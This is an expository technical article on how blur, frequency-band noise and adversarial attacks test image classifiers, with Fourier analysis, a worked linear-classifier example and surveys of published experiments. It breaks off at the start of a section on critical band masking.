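# Blur and frequency-band noise as tests of vision models, compared with adversarial attacks

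## Spatial frequency, blur, band noise and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Its robustness is how well it keeps returning the right label when the picture changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers test this with two kinds of altered picture. In an adversarial attack, they search for a small change that makes one particular classifier fail. Other tests use a fixed procedure, such as blurring the picture or adding random noise, that is the same for every classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe this as the difference between worst-case and average-case performance.

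Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Coarse layout, such as a bright sky over a dark field, is low frequency, and fine detail, such as individual hairs, is high frequency. Blur and noise are more informative tests when the tester controls which frequencies they affect. Adversarial perturbations also have a frequency content, so all of these tests can be compared by frequency.

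### An image as a sum of waves

Take a greyscale image of $N \times N$ pixels with brightness $x[m,n]$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of waves, one for each pair $(u,v)$:

$$\hat{x}[u,v] = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[m,n]\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N}$$

Each wave is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that completes $u$ cycles along one side of the image and $v$ along the other. The coefficient $\hat{x}[u,v]$ is a complex number. Its absolute value gives the wave's amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and its angle gives the phase (where the stripes are). The wave with $u=v=0$ is the average brightness. Adding all the waves together returns the original pixels exactly. For a colour image, one transforms the red, green and blue channels separately.

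The frequency of a wave, regardless of its orientation, is $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ cycles per image. Dividing by $N$ gives cycles per pixel. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take images 224 pixels wide. At this size, 28 cycles per image is 0.125 cycles per pixel, or one light-dark pair every 8 pixels. The finest stripes that fit on a pixel grid alternate at every pixel, which is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or 112 cycles per image at the same size.

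The two units are easy to confuse when comparing datasets. Images in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, are only 32 pixels wide, so their finest horizontal or vertical stripes have 16 cycles per image. The "high frequencies" in a CIFAR-10 study would be fairly coarse structure in an ImageNet photograph.

Vision researchers often divide spatial frequencies into octaves, each spanning a doubling of frequency. For example, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, cut the range of a 224-pixel image at 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.

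### Where natural images have their energy

Photographs spread their contrast unevenly over these waves. The classic study is Field (1987), *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, of cells in the visual cortex. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) credits Field with the observation that power (squared amplitude) falls roughly as $1/f^2$ as frequency $f$ rises. The exponent varies with the pictures. The physicists Ruderman and Bialek found an exponent of 1.81 in their photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, according to Batterman and Woodward (2025) in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found about 3 for a set of 96-pixel images popular in machine learning.

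Batterman and Woodward retell Ruderman's explanation of why the spectra of real scenes follow a power law. It starts with a toy world of overlapping cardboard cut-outs, each painted a random grey. Brightness is constant within a cut-out and changes abruptly at its border. If the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law, zooming in or out leaves the mixture of smooth regions and sudden edges statistically the same, so the spectrum has no preferred scale. Real scenes are similar enough for the explanation to apply, because they contain things of many sizes at many distances.

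The common summary that natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies is true but needs some care, because there are more waves at high frequencies. The number of waves in a thin ring of radius $f$ grows in proportion to $f$. Multiplying that by a power of $1/f^2$ shows that the ring's energy is proportional to $1/f$, so every octave holds the same total. Brelstaff et al. (1995) likewise describe roughly equal information in each octave. In a 224-pixel image that follows the $1/f^2$ law exactly, the waves below 28 cycles per image make up about a sixteenth of those up to 112 but hold roughly 70% of the energy (leaving out average brightness). The top octave still holds about a seventh. With Randono's steeper exponent, each octave holds only half the energy of the one below it.

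White noise, an independent random number at every pixel, has the same expected power at every frequency. Three quarters of its energy up to 112 cycles per image therefore falls in the top octave. Photographs have a much smaller share of their energy in fine detail, which is why Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, treat ordinary Gaussian noise as a high-frequency corruption.

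### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve,

$$g(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2},$$

whose standard deviation $\sigma$, in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. Averaging a wave in this symmetric way leaves its frequency and position alone and only makes it weaker. The factor by which it weakens is the transfer function of the blur:

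$$H(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}, \qquad f \text{ in cycles per pixel.}$$

For concreteness, take a 224-pixel image and $\sigma = 2$ pixels.

| Cycles per image | Cycles per pixel | Amplitude left | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.031 | 93% | 86% |
| 14 | 0.063 | 73% | 54% |
| 28 | 0.125 | 29% | 8% |
| 56 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter, which means it keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones, but there is no frequency at which the blur starts. Each doubling of the frequency raises the surviving fraction of amplitude to its fourth power, so the amplitude declines slowly at first and then very fast. In this example, the blur halves the amplitude at about 21 cycles per image.

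Shao and colleagues point out that blurs meant to isolate low frequencies can leave a good deal of mid-frequency content in place. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of $\sigma = 1.5$ pixels leaves half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56. A classifier that stays accurate under that blur might be using the coarse layout or the remaining mid-frequency content.

A given $\sigma$ also means little without the image size. A blur with $\sigma = 2$ pixels on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image halves the amplitude at 3 cycles per image, which leaves little more than smears of colour. The formula also describes a continuous blur, which software can only approximate on a pixel grid. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) reports that sampling the bell curve at the pixel positions works very well once $\sigma$ exceeds about 1 pixel. At much smaller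 values, the weights can sum to more than 1, and the actual blur is narrower than $\sigma$ specifies.

A tester who wants a sharp cutoff can make one in the Fourier domain. Yin and colleagues do so by setting to zero every coefficient outside a central square and transforming back. Keeping the square around the lowest frequencies gives a low-pass filter and keeping one around the highest gives a high-pass filter; a band-pass filter keeps a chosen range in between. The price is that abrupt filters produce ringing, faint ripples alongside strong edges, which Lindeberg gives as a reason to avoid them on ordinary digital images. (Lenses that are out of focus produce yet another pattern of blur, with a transfer function of its own.)

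### Band noise

Blur takes information out of the picture. Band noise leaves the picture's own information where it was and puts random structure on top, in a range of frequencies the tester chooses. The recipe goes like this:

1. Draw an independent Gaussian random number for every pixel.
2. Filter this white noise so that only the waves in the chosen band remain.
3. Rescale the result to a fixed norm, that is, a fixed overall size.
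4. Add it to the image.
5. Clip any pixel value that has left the permitted range, usually 0 to 1.

Step 3 is what makes bands comparable. An octave contains about four times as many waves as the octave below it, so without rescaling the higher band would carry about four times the noise energy, and a larger drop in accuracy there might reflect nothing but the larger dose. The usual norm is the Euclidean or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Yin and colleagues, working on CIFAR-10, gave the filtered noise in each colour channel an L2 norm of 8. A channel has 1,024 pixels, so this is a typical change of $8/\sqrt{1024} = 0.25$ per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Nobody would miss it. (In the limiting case of a single wave, the same idea produces a Fourier heat map, an error rate for every frequency and orientation.)

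Clipping can spoil the experiment because cutting off the peaks of the noise adds frequencies outside the band, especially where the picture is already very bright or very dark. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, avoided this by converting their 224-pixel images to grey and reducing the contrast to 20% before adding noise in octave-wide bands at several strengths. The classifiers therefore saw low-contrast grey pictures, unlike most of what they had trained on, which matters when comparing the results with those of studies in full colour and contrast.

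### Adversarial attacks

An attack replaces the random draw with an optimisation. Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with internal parameters (weights) $\theta$, $y$ for the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

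The attacker looks for the change, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the classifier most wrong. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure size. Under the L2 norm, $\epsilon$ limits the total size of the change, which the attacker can distribute anywhere in the image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

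For a neural network nobody can solve this maximisation exactly, so attacks approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. Shao and colleagues, using an L-infinity limit of 4/255, start from random noise within the limit. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise with a small change to each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it. If the step has taken the perturbation outside the limit, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats. With an L-infinity limit one update is

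$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, here just a matter of trimming every entry to lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Computing the gradient requires access to the classifier's weights, which is why people call this a white-box attack. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because a better search might find one. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new defences often fall quickly to new attacks.

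Unlike band noise, an adversarial attack has no preset frequency band. The perturbation's spectrum results from the attacker's search and depends on the classifier, the image and the algorithm. Attacks also usually make far smaller changes. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), PGD could change each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is an eighth of the typical change in the band noise of Yin and colleagues. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network still fell from 94% to zero.

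The best-known defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the learning process. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts it to lower the average loss on attacked versions of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD against the current network (the inner maximisation) and trains the network on the images the attack produces (the outer minimisation). In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 52% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 82%.

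### Common-corruption benchmarks

Blur and noise tests used to be hard to compare because each group could choose its own distortions and strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 to fix this. They applied 15 common corruptions to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, making 75 versions of the test. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Gaussian blur is in a small extra set that developers may use while tuning their methods, not in the main 15. Its closest match in the main set is defocus blur.

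To turn all this into one number, let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^{0}_{s,c}$ that of a baseline model. The mean corruption error is

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{0}_{s,c}},$$

usually given as a percentage, with lower values better. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline. The much better ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. But most of that improvement came from ResNet-50 being more accurate in general. When they counted only the increase in error over clean images, ResNet-50 came out at 105% of AlexNet, so corruption actually cost it slightly more.

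Because mCE divides a model's errors by a baseline's, it can rank two models in the opposite order from average accuracy. Yin and colleagues used their own ordinarily trained network as the baseline on CIFAR-10-C and compared an adversarially trained one with it. The adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy across the corruptions, at 81% against 77%, but its mCE was 108%, worse than the baseline's 100%. On brightness changes, its error was 13% against the baseline's 5%, a ratio of about 2.6. On pixelation, it cut the error from 27% to 15%, a larger change in percentage points, but that ratio of 0.55 does not offset the 2.6 when the ratios are averaged. An mCE therefore always needs its baseline stated.

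### Sensitivity, reliance and texture

Suppose accuracy drops when a tester adds noise between 28 and 56 cycles per image. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier uses the picture's information in that band. That doesn't follow. Write $A(\cdot)$ for accuracy on a set of images, $x + n_B$ for images with noise added in band $B$, and $x_{\setminus B}$ for images from which a filter has removed that band. Then

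$$\text{sensitivity to } B = A(x) - A(x+n_B), \qquad \text{reliance on } B = A(x) - A(x_{\setminus B}).$$

Sensitivity to a frequency band is how much a model's accuracy falls when noise or another foreign signal is added to the band, while reliance is how much it falls when the band's own content is removed. A classifier might respond strongly to fine stripes that rarely occur in photographs. Adding such stripes would greatly reduce its accuracy, but filtering them out would have almost no effect. Conversely, a classifier might depend heavily on the lowest frequencies, where photographs have so much contrast that a fixed amount of noise barely alters them. It would then show high reliance but modest sensitivity. Subramanian and colleagues note that noise and filtering give different results even for human observers.

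Researchers do not consistently distinguish "sensitivity" from "reliance". Subramanian and colleagues measure sensitivity in the sense above, but describe the resulting curve as showing which frequencies an observer relies on. Shao and colleagues use "reliance" for the share of a successful attack's energy that falls in a band, a measure that involves neither random noise nor filtering. Researchers who disagree about which frequencies a network "relies on" may therefore have measured different things.

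High frequency and texture are similarly conflated. They are related. Huang and colleagues observe that strongly low-pass-filtered images keep the outer contours of objects but lose detailed texture. But a frequency band is a range of stripe widths, and texture is a kind of visual pattern, such as fur, brick or bark. The outline of a black cat against a white wall is an abrupt step in brightness, which contains waves of every frequency, including the highest. Batterman and Woodward quote Ruderman's remark that in the Fourier domain objects "spread and superpose over many frequency bands". The stripes of a zebra that fills the frame are texture at perhaps ten cycles per image, and they are still texture if the photographer steps closer and their frequency falls further. Blur therefore removes some texture and softens outlines but leaves coarse texture in place, which makes it harder to infer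 a preference for shape or texture from a blur test.

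## What each test measures, worked out for a simple classifier

Sensitivity and reliance are easiest to tell apart in a linear classifier, where a few lines of algebra give the effects of an attack, band noise and blur. Deep networks are not linear, but many are nearly linear close to any one image, and several well-known results about networks are the linear formulas with extra conditions.

### Attacks, noise and blur on a linear classifier

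A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and checks the sign of the total:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Suppose a positive score gives the correct label. The score is then also the margin $M$, the amount by which it would have to fall before the label changed. (With more classes, each wrong class has its own margin, and the difference between two classes' weight vectors takes the place of $w$.)

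The weights form an array the size of the image, so they have a Fourier transform too. Dividing the transform by $N$ makes it preserve lengths and dot products, which means the margin splits into one contribution per frequency band:

$$M = b + \sum_B w_B \cdot x_B, \qquad \|w\|^2 = \sum_B \|w_B\|^2.$$

Here $w_B$ and $x_B$ are the parts of the weights and the image that lie in band $B$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the L2 norm.

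An attacker who can add any perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ lowers the margin most by pointing it opposite to $w$. The margin then falls by $\epsilon\|w\|$, so the smallest successful attack has norm $M/\|w\|$. The fraction of this attack's energy in band $B$ is $\|w_B\|^2/\|w\|^2$.

Band noise of norm $\epsilon$ points in a random direction among the $d_B$ dimensions of its band. It raises the margin as often as it lowers it, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is $\epsilon\|w_B\|/\sqrt{d_B}$. The shift is a sum of many small random terms and therefore close to normally distributed, which gives

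$$P(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{M\sqrt{d_B}}{\epsilon\,\|w_B\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The factor $\sqrt{d_B}$ is the price of not knowing the weights. In a band with 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/32 of its length along $w_B$.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove a more general version in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They allow Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the noise at different pixels varies together, and fix its total variance at 1. Up to constants, the noise needed to cause errors is $\|w\|/\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|$ times the size of the smallest attack. For band noise this ratio is $\sqrt{d_B}\,\|w\|/\|w_B\|$, which agrees with the two formulas above.

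Blur multiplies each wave in the image by the transfer function $H(f)$, so it changes the margin by

$$\Delta M = \sum_f \big(H(f) - 1\big)\, \hat{x}(f)\, \hat{w}(f)^*,$$

where the star marks the complex conjugate. A sharp filter that sets $H$ to zero in band $B$ simply subtracts $w_B \cdot x_B$. The image's own content appears in this formula, while the shift from noise depends only on the weights. Noise therefore measures weights, and blur measures weights multiplied by what the image contains.

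### An example with two bands

Suppose a classifier has a low and a high frequency band of 1,000 dimensions each and no constant term. Its weights have norm 1 in the low band and 3 in the high band. For one image, the low band contributes 4 to the margin $M$ and the high band contributes 0.5, so $M = 4.5$.

| | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Margin after deleting the band | 0.5 | 4 |
| Typical shift from noise of norm 20 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
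| Error rate under that noise | below one in a trillion | 0.9% |
| Smallest attack using only that band | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The classifier gets nearly all its evidence from the low band but is far more sensitive to noise in the high band. An attacker who can use both bands needs a perturbation of norm $4.5/\sqrt{10} = 1.42$, with 90% of its energy in the high band. This norm is less than a tenth of the noise's, yet the noise causes an error less than 1% of the time.

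Neither deletion changes this image's label, because both leave the margin above zero. Accuracy counts the margins that stay positive, so a tester would see the low band's importance only by testing many images, including some with smaller margins.

Building a filter that removes the high band into the classifier makes it harder to attack, because the attacker can then act only through the low-band weights. But an attack of norm 4 still succeeds. If the tester instead filters the image first and then lets the attacker add anything to it, the classifier keeps its high-band weights and has lost 0.5 of its margin. The smallest successful attack shrinks to norm 1.26, so the filtered image is slightly easier to attack than the original.

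A frequency band is one kind of subspace, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how large an attack must be when confined to a subspace. For a randomly chosen subspace with $m$ of the image's $d$ dimensions, the attack must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an unrestricted one, so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions requires an attack only about ten times as large. They tested this on LeNet and VGG networks, and the average ratio was within 10% of the prediction even for subspaces that small. In the example, a random subspace with half the dimensions would require a norm of about 2.0. The two bands require 1.5 and 4.5 instead because the classifier's weights favour one of them.

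Deleting a band changes the image by $-x_B$. If the linear classifier relies on that band, $x_B$ lines up with $w_B$ much better than a random vector would, so deletion should reduce the margin more than random noise of the same norm. In contrast, *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that added noise hurt performance more than filtering did in two models that take both images and text. One possible reason is that large, unfamiliar noise disrupts a network in ways that no linear classifier with fixed weights can reproduce.

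### From noise errors to the nearest adversarial example

The error formula also works backwards. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and let $\mu$ be the resulting error rate. If the decision boundary (the surface on which the classifier's label changes) is flat, the distance from the clean image $x$ to the nearest error is

$$d(x, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

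where $E$ is the set of misclassified images and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation to argue that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone who knows how networks perform in noise.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the distance is 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but the size of the noise does. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so the typical noise norm is $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} = 38.8$. A classifier that gets 99% of such noisy copies right still misclassifies an image about 167 times closer to the clean image than a typical copy is. A flat boundary is enough to explain this, because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off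 just 1% of the surface has to pass very near the centre.

The same relation works band by band. In the example above, high-band noise of norm 20 has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{1000} = 0.63$ per dimension, and the 0.9% error rate then gives a distance of 1.5. This is the smallest attack inside the high band, not the smallest overall. The distances $D_B$ for separate bands combine as

$$\frac{1}{D^2} = \sum_B \frac{1}{D_B^2},$$

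which returns 1.42 from 1.5 and 4.5. So if the boundary really were flat, a tester could predict the smallest attack from band noise alone, provided the noise in each band was strong enough to cause errors that one can count.

Ford and colleagues tested the full-spectrum version on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than its performance on noise would predict.

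Noise tests can also be used to check defences against adversarial attacks. Several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to resist attacks only because they made gradients useless to the attacker. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Noise tests need no gradients, so a defence cannot pass them by interfering with gradients.

### Where curved boundaries break the formula

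The formula assumes that the boundary stays flat over a long distance. In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, a noisy copy lies 38.8 away from the clean image, and nearly all of that displacement is parallel to the boundary, which is only 0.23 from the clean image. If the boundary curved equally in all directions, its radius of curvature would have to be well above 3,200, because at that radius it would bend by about 0.23 over that distance. Fawzi and colleagues give a precise condition of this kind for their subspace result, which requires a flatter boundary when the subspace has fewer dimensions. In the two-dimensional slices they plotted, boundaries were nearly flat except where the regions of several classes met.

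Curvature in the decision boundary can make the estimate too large or too small. If the errors formed a narrow spike that reached almost to the clean image, random noise would nearly always miss it, and the formula would put the nearest error much too far away. If the classifier were instead correct everywhere inside a ball of radius 38.8 around the image and wrong outside, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would cause errors half the time, and the formula would give a distance of zero when the true distance is 38.8.

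Ford and colleagues' own examples include a milder failure. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label found an error at 0.189, so the estimate was reasonable. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The rate of poodle errors estimates the distance to the poodle boundary, which may not be the nearest one.

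The relation fails for a network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network resists small perturbations by thresholding pixels to black or white, which is a strongly non-linear step. Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

If Gaussian noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a *noisy* image to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary gives this maximum distance. The inequality does not limit the distance from the original clean image to its nearest error.

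The converse inference, that few noise errors mean a classifier is safe from attack, is even weaker. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports that even for an image highly vulnerable to attack, the number of random samples needed to expect a single error may grow exponentially with the dimension. Large noise avoids this problem, but the inference then depends on the boundary staying flat far from the image.

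### Fourier sensitivity from gradients

For a network there is no single weight vector, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels plays the same role for small changes around one image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use it to define a frequency profile without adding any noise. They prove that the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, so long as the transform preserves lengths. The procedure is then short:

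1. Compute the gradient of the loss for an image and average it over the three colour channels.
2. Take its Fourier transform and square the amplitudes to get power.
3. Add up the power in each ring of equal frequency and divide by the total, leaving out the average brightness.
4. Average the resulting shares over many images (1,000 in their experiments).

For the linear classifier above, the profile would be 10% low and 90% high, the same as the energy split of the smallest attack. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of PGD perturbations resembled these profiles, as expected, since PGD follows the gradient. The profiles of ordinary networks varied with the training data, peaking at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, at low frequencies on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and in the middle on ImageNet.

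Several choices in the definition limit what a profile can show. Dividing by the total discards the gradient's overall size, so a fragile network and a sturdy one can have the same profile. Averaging over colours cancels any weights that compare red with green. Because step 3 adds power over a ring instead of averaging it, rings with more waves count for more. Over most of the range, a gradient with equal power in every wave would therefore look like a preference for high frequencies. Band noise of fixed norm does not have this bias, since its effect depends on $\|w_B\|/\sqrt{d_B}$.

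Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the profiles matched the networks' errors under single-frequency noise. The CIFAR-10 network made most errors when the noise was at medium to high frequencies, and the SVHN network when it was at low to medium ones. The profiles matched the results of low-pass filtering less well. One network was trained on 25 ImageNet classes with a penalty on gradient power below about 75 cycles per image, which pushed its profile towards the highest frequencies. If the profile showed which frequencies the network relied on, removing everything above 37 cycles per image should have caused a large drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, while an ordinary network's fell from 85% to 77%. As in the two-band example, a classifier can have most of its gradient at high frequencies and still get most of its evidence from low ones.

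### The signal-to-noise account

A different approach starts from the image and the perturbation and leaves the classifier out at first. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, work presented at a conference in 2025, define a signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency $r$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(r) = \frac{\text{average power of the image at } r}{\text{average power of the perturbation at } r}.$$

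For white noise on a photograph with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, this ratio falls to a quarter with each octave. Luo and colleagues measured it for four corruptions and four attacks, all scaled to 10% of the image's energy, and found that it declined as frequency rose. They therefore call low-frequency features robust and high-frequency features non-robust. They attribute the decline to photographs having steep spectra while many perturbations do not. This cannot explain the decline for Gaussian blur, one of the four corruptions, because blur changes each wave in proportion to the wave itself. The image's spectrum therefore cancels, and the ratio is $1/(1-H)^2$.

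To connect this with a model, they divide the spectrum into eight bands and test all 256 combinations of bands kept and deleted. They measure how much the model relies on a band by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average improvement in the model's predictions when that band is added to a combination of the others. For the margin in the linear example, the Shapley values would be exactly the contributions of 4 and 0.5.

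The account then assumes that relying more on robust features makes a model more robust. In the supporting experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on modified images from STL-10, a set of small photographs. Each modified image combined either the low or the high frequencies of the correct picture with the remaining frequencies of a random one. The network trained on low frequencies generalised better and was more robust to Gaussian noise. Across networks trained on ImageNet, a single score computed from the eight importances correlated with mCE and with errors under two gradient attacks, white noise and blur.

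Those correlations should be discounted somewhat. The score gives each band 0.75 times the weight of the band below, and Luo and colleagues chose 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness. The score also measures departure from an even spread in either direction. By its formula, a model that used only the lowest band would score 0.52, and one that used only the highest would score 0.30, well above a model that used all bands about equally.

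The larger problem is that a high signal-to-noise ratio implies robustness to random noise much more reliably than robustness to attacks. Suppose the low band of the image in the two-band example has norm 45. An attack of norm 4.5 in that band leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 and still changes the label, because the whole attack points against the weights. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that carefully designed low-frequency perturbations can fool networks. The example classifier would also score well on their measure of importance, because 89% of its margin comes from the low band, yet an attack of norm 1.42 is enough to change its label.

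## Experiments that add noise at chosen frequencies

Since a noise test requires only a network's answers, researchers can give the same test to a network and to a person.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues made the frequency band as narrow as it can be, a single wave, and tested the waves one at a time:

1. Choose a frequency and orientation $(i,j)$ and build the striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that wave. Its Fourier transform is zero except at $(i,j)$ and at the mirror-image position, which every real-valued wave also occupies. Scale the pattern to an L2 norm of 1.
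2. Add the pattern to a test image $X$ at a fixed norm $v$, treating each colour channel independently:
$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$
Here $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, which decides which stripes are light and which are dark.
3. Do this for many images and record the classifier's error rate.
4. Repeat for each $(i,j)$ and plot the error rates as a grid of colours, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

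On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used $v = 4$ and averaged over 1,000 test images. On ImageNet, they used $v = 15.7$ and the whole validation set. A wave of norm $v$ on an $N \times N$ channel has amplitude $v\sqrt{2}/N$. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the stripes therefore brighten and darken the picture by up to 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on ImageNet, which is enough for anyone to see. On both datasets, a normally trained network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies.

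The ImageNet map covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which reach 31 cycles per image horizontally and vertically, whereas a 224-pixel image can hold 112. The "high" frequencies at the edge of the map are therefore in the middle of the full range, so the map gives no information about the finest detail. It does show that the fragility begins at fairly coarse stripes.

Some of the pattern probably comes from fixing the norm. The amplitude of the waves in a photograph falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so an added wave of fixed norm is about ten times stronger relative to the photograph's content at 10 cycles per image than at 1. A classifier that tolerated the same *relative* disturbance at every frequency would also produce a map with a safe centre and fragile surroundings. Octave-wide noise largely avoids this problem because photographs have about the same energy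 in every octave.

With larger waves, the test starts to resemble an attack. Certain single waves of norm 24 cut ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, and some of norm 15.7 cut it to below 30%, although a person could still recognise the objects. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such waves without access to the weights, and they credit Tsuzuku and Sato with making the same observation at about the same time. The wave is the same for every picture, as in a corruption benchmark, but the experimenter chose it because it causes errors. At norm 24, the stripes reach an amplitude of about 39 grey levels out of 255, roughly ten times the 4/255 limit common in PGD tests.

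Yin and colleagues also spread noise of norm 8 over more waves, using square windows of various widths around either the lowest or the highest frequencies. The narrowest low-frequency window they discuss is 3 wide and contains only the average brightness and waves with at most one cycle along each side. Under this very smooth noise, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as networks trained on noisy or attacked images. Under high-frequency noise, it did much worse than either. Every network received the same noise, so the steep spectrum of photographs cannot explain why the ranking reversed.

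*FastDINOv2* (2025) uses heat maps to compare DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with a variant that starts its training on coarse image content. The variant made far fewer errors near the centre of the map and somewhat fewer at other medium and high frequencies, but more in a range between middle and high. A test of only a few bands could have missed either the gain or the loss.

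Averaging a map can hide such trade-offs. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) summarizes the CIFAR-10 maps of heavily pruned networks with two scores, one for low frequencies ($|i|+|j| \le 8$) and one for all the others. The paper also averages over the whole map. Only 145 of the 1,024 positions on a 32 × 32 grid are low-frequency, so this average gives the high frequencies about six times as much weight as the low ones.

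### Critical band masking

Fletcher developed critical band masking to find the range of sound frequencies an auditory filter responds to, and Solomon and Pelli adapted it in 1994 to find which spatial frequencies people use to read letters. If noise in one band makes letters unreadable and noise in another band doesn't impair reading, the reader presumably depends on the first band. The filter found this way is called a channel.

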